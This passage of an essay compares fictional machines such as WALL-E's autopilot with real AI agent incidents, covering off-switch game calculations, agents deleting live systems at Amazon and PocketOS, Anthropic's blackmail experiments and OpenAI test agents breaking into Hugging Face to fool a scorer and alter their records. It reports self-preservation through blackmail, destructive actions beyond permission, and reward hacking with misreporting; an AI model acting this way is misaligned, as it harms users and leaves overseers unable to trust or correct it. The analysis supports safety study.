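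The 2026 paper is about how to choose the weight. Earlier versions fixed it in advance, which is hard for a designer who doesn't know where thresholds like 6/7 and 4 lie. The new method adjusts the weight while the system is running and gives a statistical guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That should suit a system that makes many small mistakes, but it would be less reassuring for the crew of this ship, because the first mistake could kill them all.

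### What to compare the result with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the machine starts work. But the world also changes on its own, as people age, move about and leave. A droid penalized for any difference from the starting state has a reason to prevent those changes. If it went far enough, it would keep the crew in bed, as the WAU does.

Comparing the result with what would have happened if the droid had done nothing avoids that problem. But 82 per cent of this ship's systems have failed, so the crew might die anyway. If so, killing them makes less difference, and the impact of harvesting might drop from 8 to 2. With the original reward of 10, harvesting now scores 10 − 2β, which beats waiting at every β below 6 and doing nothing at every β below 5. Again no weight makes the droid wait. This baseline protects people least when they are already in danger, which is often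 when somebody sends for a repair machine.

It can also give a droid a reason to kill someone it has saved. Suppose a droid earns its reward by reviving an engineer who would otherwise have died. She is dead in the baseline, so every hour she stays alive counts as impact, and the droid can reduce its penalty by killing her after collecting the reward.

The "stepwise" in Krakovna and colleagues' title refers to a way around this, in which the machine compares each action with doing nothing at that same moment. Once the engineer has recovered, doing nothing leaves her alive, so killing her counts as a new change. But if the droid accidentally starts a fire, doing nothing at the next step means letting it burn, so the droid receives no penalty for standing by and may even receive one for putting the fire out. The penalty has to come when the fire starts, and the droid can anticipate it only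 if it can predict that its action will cause a fire.

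## AUTO in WALL-E: an order that outlived its reason

In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), directed by Andrew Stanton, a starship's autopilot called AUTO receives an order that makes sense at the time, unlike the repair droids' order, which was dangerous from the start. AUTO is still obeying its order almost 700 years later, when the reason for it no longer exists.

### The message of 2110

In about 2105, a corporation called Buy n Large moves people off Earth because rubbish has covered it. The passengers of the starliner *Axiom* expect a five-year cruise while robots clean up. Under Operation Recolonize, the company's plan for bringing them home, probes search Earth for plants. If one brings back a living specimen, the captain puts it in a machine called the holo-detector and the ship flies home.

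In 2110, when the cruise should have been ending, the head of the company sends the autopilots a second message. The film's screenplay, posted online as *wall e script*, describes him as haggard and wearing an emergency oxygen vest. He reports that the clean-up has failed and that rising toxicity has made life on Earth unsustainable. He then gives the autopilots order A113, which tells them to take control of everything and not return to Earth. Afterward, he puts on a gas mask and runs.

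His evidence seems sound, since he needs the mask himself. But he also has a less respectable reason. Rather than try to fix the problem, he says, "it'll just be easier for everyone to remain in space" (quoted in Shmoop's *WALL-E Duty Quotes*).

The message is labeled top secret and meant only for the autopilot. The film doesn't explain why. The company may have wanted to avoid a panic among people who had signed up for five years, but that is a guess. Because of the secrecy, the captains didn't know about the order and couldn't question or cancel it. The man who could have withdrawn it was fleeing for his life, and the film shows no later message from anyone. The order included no instruction to check whether it still applied.

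The company also left the old return system running. The *Axiom* still sends probes to Earth every year, and its holo-detector still works. When a probe called EVE comes back with a seedling, the ship's public procedure for going home conflicts with its secret order never to return.

### The plant, the captain and the switch

AUTO first tries to get rid of the evidence. It wakes the captain and reports EVE's find, as procedure requires, but when the captain has EVE's compartment opened, the plant is gone. AUTO tells him that EVE's memory is faulty. AUTO's assistant, a small robot called GO-4, has taken the plant and later puts it in an escape pod set to self-destruct.

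The plant survives, and EVE takes it to the captain, who tells AUTO to start the holo-detector. AUTO replies that they can't go home and that the reason is classified. When the captain orders it to explain, AUTO plays him the secret message, whereas HAL never told Bowman its secret. But AUTO still will not turn the ship round.

The captain points out that the message is nearly 700 years old and that the plant proves it wrong. In the exchange quoted on IMDb's *WALL·E (2008)* page, AUTO answers, "Irrelevant, Captain." It adds that people will survive on the *Axiom*, and the captain shouts that he wants to live, not survive. When he announces that they are going home that day, GO-4 throws the plant down a rubbish chute. AUTO gives WALL-E, the rubbish-compacting robot that found the plant, a nearly fatal electric shock and locks the captain in his quarters.

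The captain lures AUTO down by pretending to hold the plant, then grabs AUTO and hangs on. During the fight AUTO tips the ship so steeply that the passengers slide across the deck. The captain finally reaches a control panel on AUTO's column and flicks the switch from automatic to manual, which stops AUTO at once. Disabling HAL took longer because Bowman had to pull out its memory piece by piece.

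AUTO had almost 700 years to disable that switch and apparently never tried. Staying on is an instrumental goal for a machine that has to keep a ship away from Earth, so Omohundro's argument suggests that AUTO should have tried. Perhaps no captain had ever given it reason to expect a shutdown.

### An order with no end

The order "Do not return to Earth" expressed the company's intent. If the passengers had seen the message in 2110, most of them would probably have agreed with it, and a tester would have found nothing wrong with keeping the ship away. We could still call this a misspecified objective, because the order leaves out the words "while the Earth is toxic". But comparing the order with what people wanted at the time would not have exposed the omission, because finding it required asking what could make the order wrong later.

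Earth's poisonous air justified the message's order to stay away, but it never justified the order to take command of the ship from its captain.

Watching AUTO wouldn't have revealed the fault either. Every probe before EVE came back without a plant, and each time that was a fair reason to stay in space. A machine that based its decision on those results would have behaved just as AUTO did until the first plant arrived. The CoinRun agent's fault likewise didn't show as long as the coin stayed at the right.

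An expiry date would have helped. If A113 had lapsed after 50 years unless somebody renewed it, the ship would not have immediately returned to a toxic Earth, because the older procedure still required a plant. The company had already written that test for when to reconsider returning, but A113 overrode it.

The test was a weak one, though. A single seedling doesn't show that people can breathe the air, and WALL-E finds this one inside an old refrigerator. Suppose the Earth stays toxic and each yearly search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly suggesting that it is safe. Over the 695 years between the message and EVE's return, the chance of at least one false alarm is

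1 − 0.999^695 ≈ 0.50

A ship that went home at the first positive result would thus have had an even chance of landing its passengers on a poisonous planet. If a second, independent search had to confirm the first, the chance would fall to about 1 in 1,400. AUTO would have been right to ask for more evidence, and it had a ship that could take EVE back to look, but it tried to destroy the plant instead.

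### When a machine gains by waiting

AUTO treats the captain's order to go home as if it contained no information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would treat such an order as informative and have a reason to let a person stop it.

In the game, a robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The payoff is 0 if the robot is off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain how good the action is, and the person knows.

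Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it waits, and the person blocks the action only when it is bad, it can expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting doubles the expected value, even though the robot already thought the action was probably good. A sensible person presses the switch only when the action would do harm, so the robot does better by its own standards if it leaves the switch alone.

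More generally, let *U* be the action's value to the person and π(*U*) the probability that the person allows it. Then

gain from waiting = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The last term is the best the robot can do without asking, either by acting or by switching itself off. In the example, the gain is 8 − 4 = 4, which equals the expected harm the person prevents, 0.2 × 20.

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, because a perfect judge would always let it go ahead. If the person wrongly blocks the action one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. The table shows how this incentive changes as the robot grows more confident. In the last column, the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

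| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible judge, the robot prefers acting alone to waiting once its confidence exceeds 18/19, or about 94.7 per cent.

AUTO behaves like the robot in the bottom row, but making it less certain might not be enough. The robot in the game is trying to do what is good for the person, but AUTO says that it must follow its directive. If its only goal is to keep the ship away from Earth, it can't use the captain's wishes to judge how well it is doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing by waiting for a person's choice if it regards that choice as random. AUTO's designers would have had to give it the goal of benefiting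 the passengers and have it treat the message of 2110 as evidence about what would benefit them. That evidence was strong in 2110 but became much weaker once a plant was growing.

### People who err and machines that learn

One objection to letting people switch off a machine is that they may judge badly when to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. The *Axiom*'s captain isn't a much better judge than the toddler. He has to learn how to open a book, and he thinks that farmers grow pizza. AUTO would have had a reasonable defense if it had argued that the captain's judgment was poor.

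How often people err, and in which situations, therefore matters a great deal. The original calculations used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and a formula for human error in which serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. A toddler's errors, for example, may be unrelated to the stakes. The paper extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of error.

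The designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with no idea what people want is easy to stop but not much use, because it doesn't know which action to propose. Its uncertainty can also shrink as it learns. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that works out what a person wants from a series of orders, some of them mistaken. It did better for the person than a robot that obeyed every order, but it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

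That is an improvement only if the robot knows what people can care about. In the model used by Milli and colleagues, the robot refuses an order if no preferences it can consider would make that order the best choice. A robot whose model leaves out something people value therefore disobeys more than it should. AUTO talks as if survival were the only thing its passengers could want. On that view, leaving a safe ship for a damaged planet is always a mistake, even when the captain orders it.

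Milli and colleagues suggest giving the robot too many features rather than too few, since extra features make it more obedient. They also say that one common type of learning robot should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if it is about to refuse one, its model is probably missing something and it should obey for the time being. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

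Even a person who never makes a mistake may know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI helping a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth 5 on version 2.0 but −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

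If the AI always asks before running the code, the best she can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The AI does better to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. Even though the AI acts in her interest and she is perfectly rational, the best plan sometimes has it run code without asking her.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if the person knows everything the machine knows, at least one optimal plan has the machine always wait. This makes the secrecy of A113 look worse. Before the captain saw the message, AUTO could have argued that he wasn't fit to decide. It can't argue that once he has watched the message with the plant in his hands, because he then seems to know everything relevant that AUTO knows.

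### Who else could fly the ship?

AUTO nearly wins because the passengers depend on the ship for everything, not because it is especially clever. The captain fools it with a recorded image of the plant and beats it in a fight, though he can barely stand. The passengers ride in self-steering chairs, and one who falls out can't get up again. The captain complains that the morning announcements are the one thing he gets to do. AUTO can cut off his power and communications and send security robots through the corridors. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, it didn't have to take people's work away from them, because Buy n Large had sold the cruise partly on the promise that nobody would need to walk.

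This dependence can make even a working off switch useless. The off-switch game sets the value of a shutdown at 0, but if nobody aboard can fly the ship, a shutdown might be worth −30. A sensible person would then allow even the action worth −20, because drifting through space would be worse. Waiting for that person's decision is therefore worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the robot no longer gains anything by asking.

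The captain is lucky that the company left the holo-detector in place when it cancelled the return. As soon as AUTO is off, he levels the ship by hand, and the holo-detector then sets the course for Earth. Without it, he would have had to find the way home himself, with no working autopilot and no experience of steering.

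## What AI agents have done when told to fix or run a system

AUTO ran a starship for centuries, but companies give AI agents much smaller maintenance jobs, mostly changing software and the servers it runs on. Two of these jobs made the news in 2026 because an agent had apparently deleted something people were using. One deletion interrupted an Amazon service for 13 hours, and the other left car rental firms without three months of bookings over a weekend.

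### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's AI coding tool Kiro make changes to one of its systems. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings that a service runs on, and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account.

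Engineers often use the same plan for a faulty test environment, because rebuilding it from scratch is quicker than finding the fault. But if customers are using the system, the service stops until the rebuild is complete. The published accounts don't include the engineers' instruction to Kiro, so we can't tell whether it mentioned keeping the service running.

In a statement on its website, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Reuters, in a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, placed the region in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted.

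The two sides are partly answering different questions. Access controls determine what a tool can do, and on both accounts they were too loose. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these engineers didn't need a colleague's approval, which AWS normally requires. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither explanation covers why Kiro deleted the environment rather than making a smaller change, and Amazon's statement doesn't mention that choice.

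Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. An engineer with the same access could have typed the same command, though it is harder to say whether one would have. The company reports no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but its statement gives no error rates for work done with or without them.

An AWS spokesperson told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). So either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had changed the setting. Amazon hasn't said which in its statement, though a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

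AWS has since required a second person's review before anyone gets access to a live system. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with a simple user error. But a second reviewer also catches human mistakes, so the new requirement doesn't show whether a person or the AI agent made this one.

The newspaper's sources also described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon disputes where it happened. The company calls the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson said that it took place elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*. The December interruption was reversible, since the service came back and none of these accounts mentions lost data.

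### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An agent deleted its live database while working on something else, as its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent came with Cursor, a program for writing code, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. On Crane's account:

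1. The agent is doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes before customers see them, and finds a mismatch in the login credentials.
2. It decides to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looks for a token, a kind of password for programs, and finds one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses.
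4. The token turns out to work for almost anything, and Railway's system deletes the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume holds the production database, the one that customers rely on.

The deletion took nine seconds and happened on Friday 24 April 2026. In his post that Saturday, Crane put the deletion on the previous afternoon, and he calls 23 April the day before the incident. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives the 24th. Some reports, including ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), give "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday that year.

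On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect their cars. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By Monday, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

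Crane had believed the backups were gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the backups only looked unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. The loss was therefore reversible, but the agent deserves no credit for that, since nothing suggests it knew about the copies.

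Crane complains that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had access to far more than its task required because of decisions people made before it started work.

Until that week, a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once, whereas customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has now added the same delay to commands from programs. This changes how sure an agent needs to be before it acts alone. Let *p* be the chance that a deletion is a mistake, *L* the cost of that mistake, and *c* the cost of asking somebody first. Going ahead without asking makes sense only if

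*p* × *L* < *c*

If asking takes ten minutes of an engineer's time and losing a live database sets work back by 1,000 hours, the agent should ask unless the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 6,000. If somebody can undo the mistake, so that it sets work back by only an hour, the threshold rises to 1 in 6. An agent that is 99 per cent sure would be reckless to act without asking in the first case but sensible to do so in the second. The second case applies only if somebody notices the mistake within two days.

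Crane argues that written instructions, such as the agent's instructions not to do destructive things, are merely advice to a model. He thinks real limits have to come from the systems that receive the agent's commands, for example through confirmations that the agent can't complete by itself. Railway's new delay is one such limit, since it works whatever the agent has understood.

### The agent's "confession"

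After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession and makes it central to his account. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises some scepticism, because some of the details come from the chatbot itself.

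A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit the conversation so far. Here, the conversation already included a disastrous deletion and a question from the man who had lost his data. The agent could presumably reread its own commands, but the process that selected them may not have left any trace in the text. Its explanation was a new account of the event, written when it already knew the outcome.

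The deletion could have happened in at least two ways. The agent may have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, or it may never have considered what else the volume held. In either case, an agent that had just learned of the damage would probably write that it had guessed, because that is the natural apology for both mistakes. We therefore can't tell from the confession which mistake the agent made.

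The agent also seems to admit too much in its confession. The one system rule it quotes at length forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them (git is a program that tracks changes to code). Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so on a literal reading the agent hadn't broken that rule. It argues that the deletion was far worse than the commands on the list, which is a fair reading of the rule's purpose. Crane says his project had its own safety rules, which may have been broader.

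Other evidence supports parts of the confession. Crane and Abdelwahab both say that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and Railway found the command and the token that came with it. None of this can confirm what the agent says it believed at the time. The AI Incident Database's automatic classifier files the case under a lack of capability or robustness, which fits if the agent misjudged what was on the volume, but it is uncertain whether it did.

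A better way to find out why the agent deleted the volume would be to recreate the situation many times with worthless data, changing one detail at a time. If the agent stopped deleting the volume when it was labelled "production", it had probably been mistaken about what the volume was. If it still deleted the volume, the label evidently didn't affect its decision. A sceptical commenter in the forum thread *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* proposed a simple version of this test, with fake production data as bait.

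### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic used invented situations to study models' choices in an experiment on what it calls agentic misalignment. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, the company's researchers tested 16 models from several developers, working with colleagues at University College London, the Canadian AI institute Mila and a research training programme.

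The design built on an earlier test in which Anthropic placed one model, Claude Opus 4, in a fictional company with access to the internal email. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers left it only two real options, accepting the replacement or blackmailing the engineer. They also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions.

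In the larger study, each model received a mission and then met an obstacle to it. In some versions the obstacle was a plan to replace the model, and in others the company's direction clashed with the goal that the researchers had assigned. When the models had a mission, a threat to it and a chance to remove the threat by blackmail, all 16 committed blackmail at least some of the time. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives these rates for five of them:

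| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The researchers saw this consistency across developers as a sign of a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's training. Results varied much more in another part of the study, where the models had the chance to leak confidential documents. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them 4 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 6 per cent, according to the Institute for Law & AI. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's models did so 99 or 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic made both a model that rarely leaked and one that almost always did, so giving a language model a goal doesn't inevitably make it leak.

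In the most extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room. The model monitored the company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged to be of no concern, a reasonable power for a system that has to handle false alarms. Cancelling this alert would leave the executive to die. When the models both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his plans, most took actions that led to his death.

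The people in these scenes were invented, so nobody was hurt and there was nothing to reverse. The researchers also knew more about the cause than Crane or Amazon did, because they had built the threat and the conflict themselves and could remove either one. They couldn't tell from the rates alone where the models had picked up the behaviour, though fiction about machines is one possible source.

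### Were the scenes too contrived to matter?

One criticism is that real offices rarely make an AI system choose between blackmail and failure, with a compromising email within reach. Anthropic's researchers agreed, writing that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real work would usually give a model other options. They called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived" and even less likely to occur than the blackmail one.

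A member of the company's alignment team later gave the critics more material by telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the remark.

This remark is about why the team chose the scene, and a vivid scene can still produce a true result. The models did write those blackmail messages. But if the team picked blackmail because it would impress people, the rates are a poor guide to how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary work. To estimate that, we would need to know how often such a situation arises:

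cases per year = jobs per year × P(situation) × P(blackmail | situation)

The experiment measures only the last factor. With a billion jobs a year and one such dilemma in every 10 million, a rate of 96 per cent gives 96 cases. If the dilemma arose once in every 1,000 jobs, there would be 960,000. Using the lowest rate in the table instead of the highest would change either figure by less than a fifth, but we don't know how often the dilemma arises, and that could change the result ten-thousandfold. The last factor would probably be lower outside the laboratory, because a real agent could usually complain to somebody or ask for help. Anthropic claims in its safety report on Claude Opus 4 that the model generally prefers ethical means of preserving itself when it has them.

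The researchers defended the work mainly as a warning about later systems. Companies often give agents specific objectives and access to a lot of information on their users' computers, and the researchers wanted to know what such an agent does when it meets an obstacle. They also stressed that the models "didn't stumble into misaligned behavior accidentally" but worked out that it was the best way forward. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, supports their position.

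That defence is reasonable for a stress test. Engineers load a bridge beyond its normal traffic to find out where it fails, without claiming that such loads are common. The experiment shows that these models had no dependable rule against blackmail. The Institute for Law & AI goes further, concluding that current models had "virtually no hard red lines" when their goals or survival were at stake. That sounds too sweeping, since two of the models seldom leaked documents, although even they did so occasionally.

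### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some so hard that the experts who wrote them suspected they might be impossible. This wasn't a maintenance job, but it is the best-documented of these cases because OpenAI gave outside investigators records of what the agents wrote while they worked.

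Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives these dates from OpenAI's report:

1. On 8 July the main part of the attack begins, and it peaks between 11 and 13 July.
2. On 16 July Hugging Face discloses a break-in.
3. On 17 July OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack has affected its data.
4. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert.
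5. On 20 July OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it says so publicly the next day.

A 48-hour chance to undo things, like Railway's, would have expired before OpenAI knew that there was anything to undo.

The agents had no permission to touch anything outside the test, and they broke through barriers that OpenAI had put up to contain them. Kiro, by contrast, had used permissions that came with its job, and the Cursor agent had picked up a token that nobody had meant it to use. The agents in the test also ran without the kind of safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, and some of them could reason about a problem for far longer than any customer's agent could.

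The agents harmed more than one company. They obtained data from Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that an agent had also got into the systems of Modal Labs, another technology firm. Forlini doesn't mention any destroyed data, but stopping a break-in doesn't undo the loss of data already taken.

### What the agents were after

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, investigated the agents at OpenAI's invitation, working with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on it, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

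The investigators, METR and Redwood, told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it". Many news reports had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding each other on the board, the agents could already produce an answer for any problem without solving it in the intended way. Their remaining problem was that the automatic scorer might detect this. Agents also altered records of their own actions so that their answers would look honest.

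Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could solve the problems, and the scorer's verdict was a proxy objective for that. Once the agents had answers, they needed only the scorer's approval to pass, so learning how the scorer worked became an instrumental goal. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents, so nobody outside the company can check whether the wording made matters worse.

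OpenAI itself puts more weight on the impossible problems, because it found that its agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time to spend on a task that might have no solution. About 93 per cent of the discussion of tasks on the message board concerned the hardest 22 per cent, or roughly 47 times as much discussion per problem as the rest received. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but agents that had no intention of cheating would also have talked most about the problems they couldn't solve.

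The evidence about motive is better than it was for PocketOS. METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The agents wrote most of this reasoning before they knew the outcome, and nobody had asked them to explain themselves. The most common reason METR found for joining the attack was curiosity about the scorer, with the aim of tricking or tampering with it.

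Some of the transcripts also suggest that agents don't always protect themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent whose reasoning includes the line "We should obey collective". It stalls for a while, then apparently lets the others persuade it to help the group by trying an experiment that will make it fail its own test. The models in Anthropic's study, by contrast, blackmailed people to avoid being replaced.

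Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her comparison is more convincing about the agents' abilities than about their goals, because her own team found that they were mainly trying to get a pass from an automatic scorer.

The investigation covered only the week from 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. The three investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, had no strong reason to think that the model would sabotage this investigation, but he doubts that investigators will be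 able to say the same in future.

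## What the stories get right and where they mislead

The table puts the nine fictional machines beside the four real cases. HAL's row follows Clarke's account, and MOSS's covers only the first film.

| Case | Source of the goal | Fault in the goal | Are people the problem? | Resists correction? | Authority people gave it | Can anyone undo the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | Inventor's directive | Omits freedom | Yes, as a danger to themselves | Yes | Permanent freedom from human control | No |
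| Watchbirds | Written conditions, then learning | "Murder" is too broad | Yes, as murderers | Yes | To stun, and to kill as a last resort | No |
| HAL | Mission planners' orders | Orders conflict | Yes, once they plan to disconnect it | Yes | The ship | No |
| Colossus | Its designers | Counts wars, not deaths or freedom | Yes | Yes | The nuclear arsenal | No |
| VIKI | Three Laws, reinterpreted | Puts humanity above individuals | Yes | Yes | A network of household robots | No |
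| MOSS | World government | Puts civilisation above the living | Partly, as irrational | Yes | A space station | No |
| Repair droids | Repair order | No limit on materials | No, they are parts | Yes | The ship's tools and engines | No |
| The WAU | Order to preserve human life | "Human life" is undefined | No | Possibly | A station, without outside controls | No |
| AUTO | Company's secret order | No end date | No, though their wish to go home is | Yes | The ship | Mostly |
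| Kiro | Engineers' unpublished request | Unknown | No sign of it | None reported | The engineers' own permissions | Yes |
| PocketOS agent | Routine task | Unknown | No sign of it | None reported | A token that worked for almost anything | Yes |
| Models in Anthropic's experiment | Researchers' prompts | In some versions, clashes with the company's plans | Yes, by design | Yes | Email, and in one scene emergency alerts | Nobody real was hurt |
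| OpenAI's test agents | Training and an unpublished prompt | A pass from the scorer stood in for a solution | No | Broke containment and altered records | The test environment only | Not for the data taken |

In most of the fictional cases, the machine comes to see people as dangers or obstacles. Among the real cases, this happens only in Anthropic's experiment, where the researchers wrote the obstructive people into the scenario.

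The column on resistance is harder to interpret because nobody tried to stop the PocketOS agent during its nine-second deletion, so its row doesn't show that it would have accepted correction. The last column differs mainly because the fictional machines kill people, while the two deletions affected computer systems that people could restore.

Writers invented the first nine cases for drama, and the two deletions and the break-in became public because something had gone wrong. The table leaves out maintenance jobs that agents finished without trouble, so we can't use it to estimate how common these failures are.

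### What holds up

The stories are right that a machine can do harm without malice. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, argues that the risk from very capable AI comes from indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and they hunted the sea mink to extinction without intending to exterminate it. Eden blames films like *The Terminator* for making the subject look like a fantasy about robot uprisings, and prefers the subtler machines of *2001* and *Ex Machina*. The repair droids would have illustrated indifference better than HAL, because HAL may be frightened.

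The stories are also right that an order can leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts gridworlds from 2017 for language models and compares the reward an agent observes with a safety objective hidden from it. Leading models earned high rewards but did worse on the hidden objectives, without any training on these tasks. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so good scores call for caution too. The paper concludes that the problem follows from giving capable models a proxy objective, but results from such simple environments are weak evidence of how often it occurs in real maintenance work.

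Some AI systems treat oversight as another obstacle, as HAL and AUTO do. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and received reports of incidents from inside the company. In some of them, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also seen it try to deceive people or get around restrictions more often. This is far less serious than HAL locking an astronaut out of his ship, but the model was working against the people who were supposed to check on it.

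Finally, people in the stories grant power without keeping a check on it, and the companies in the two deletion cases did the same. But the President gives Colossus the missiles deliberately, as a matter of policy, while PocketOS had a powerful token in an unrelated file and didn't know what the token could do. A company can therefore grant too much power by accident even if it would never do so deliberately.

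### What misleads

In fiction the goal is usually a sentence, and a careful reader can find the flaw in it. Real AI agents also receive written instructions, but much of their behaviour comes from training and isn't written down anywhere. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks and about 30 per cent on another. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on the second collection because it could see the whole scoring function, although those tasks may also have been harder. Nobody told o3 to cheat, and it earned no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so it had probably picked up the habit in training, where cheating had been rewarded.

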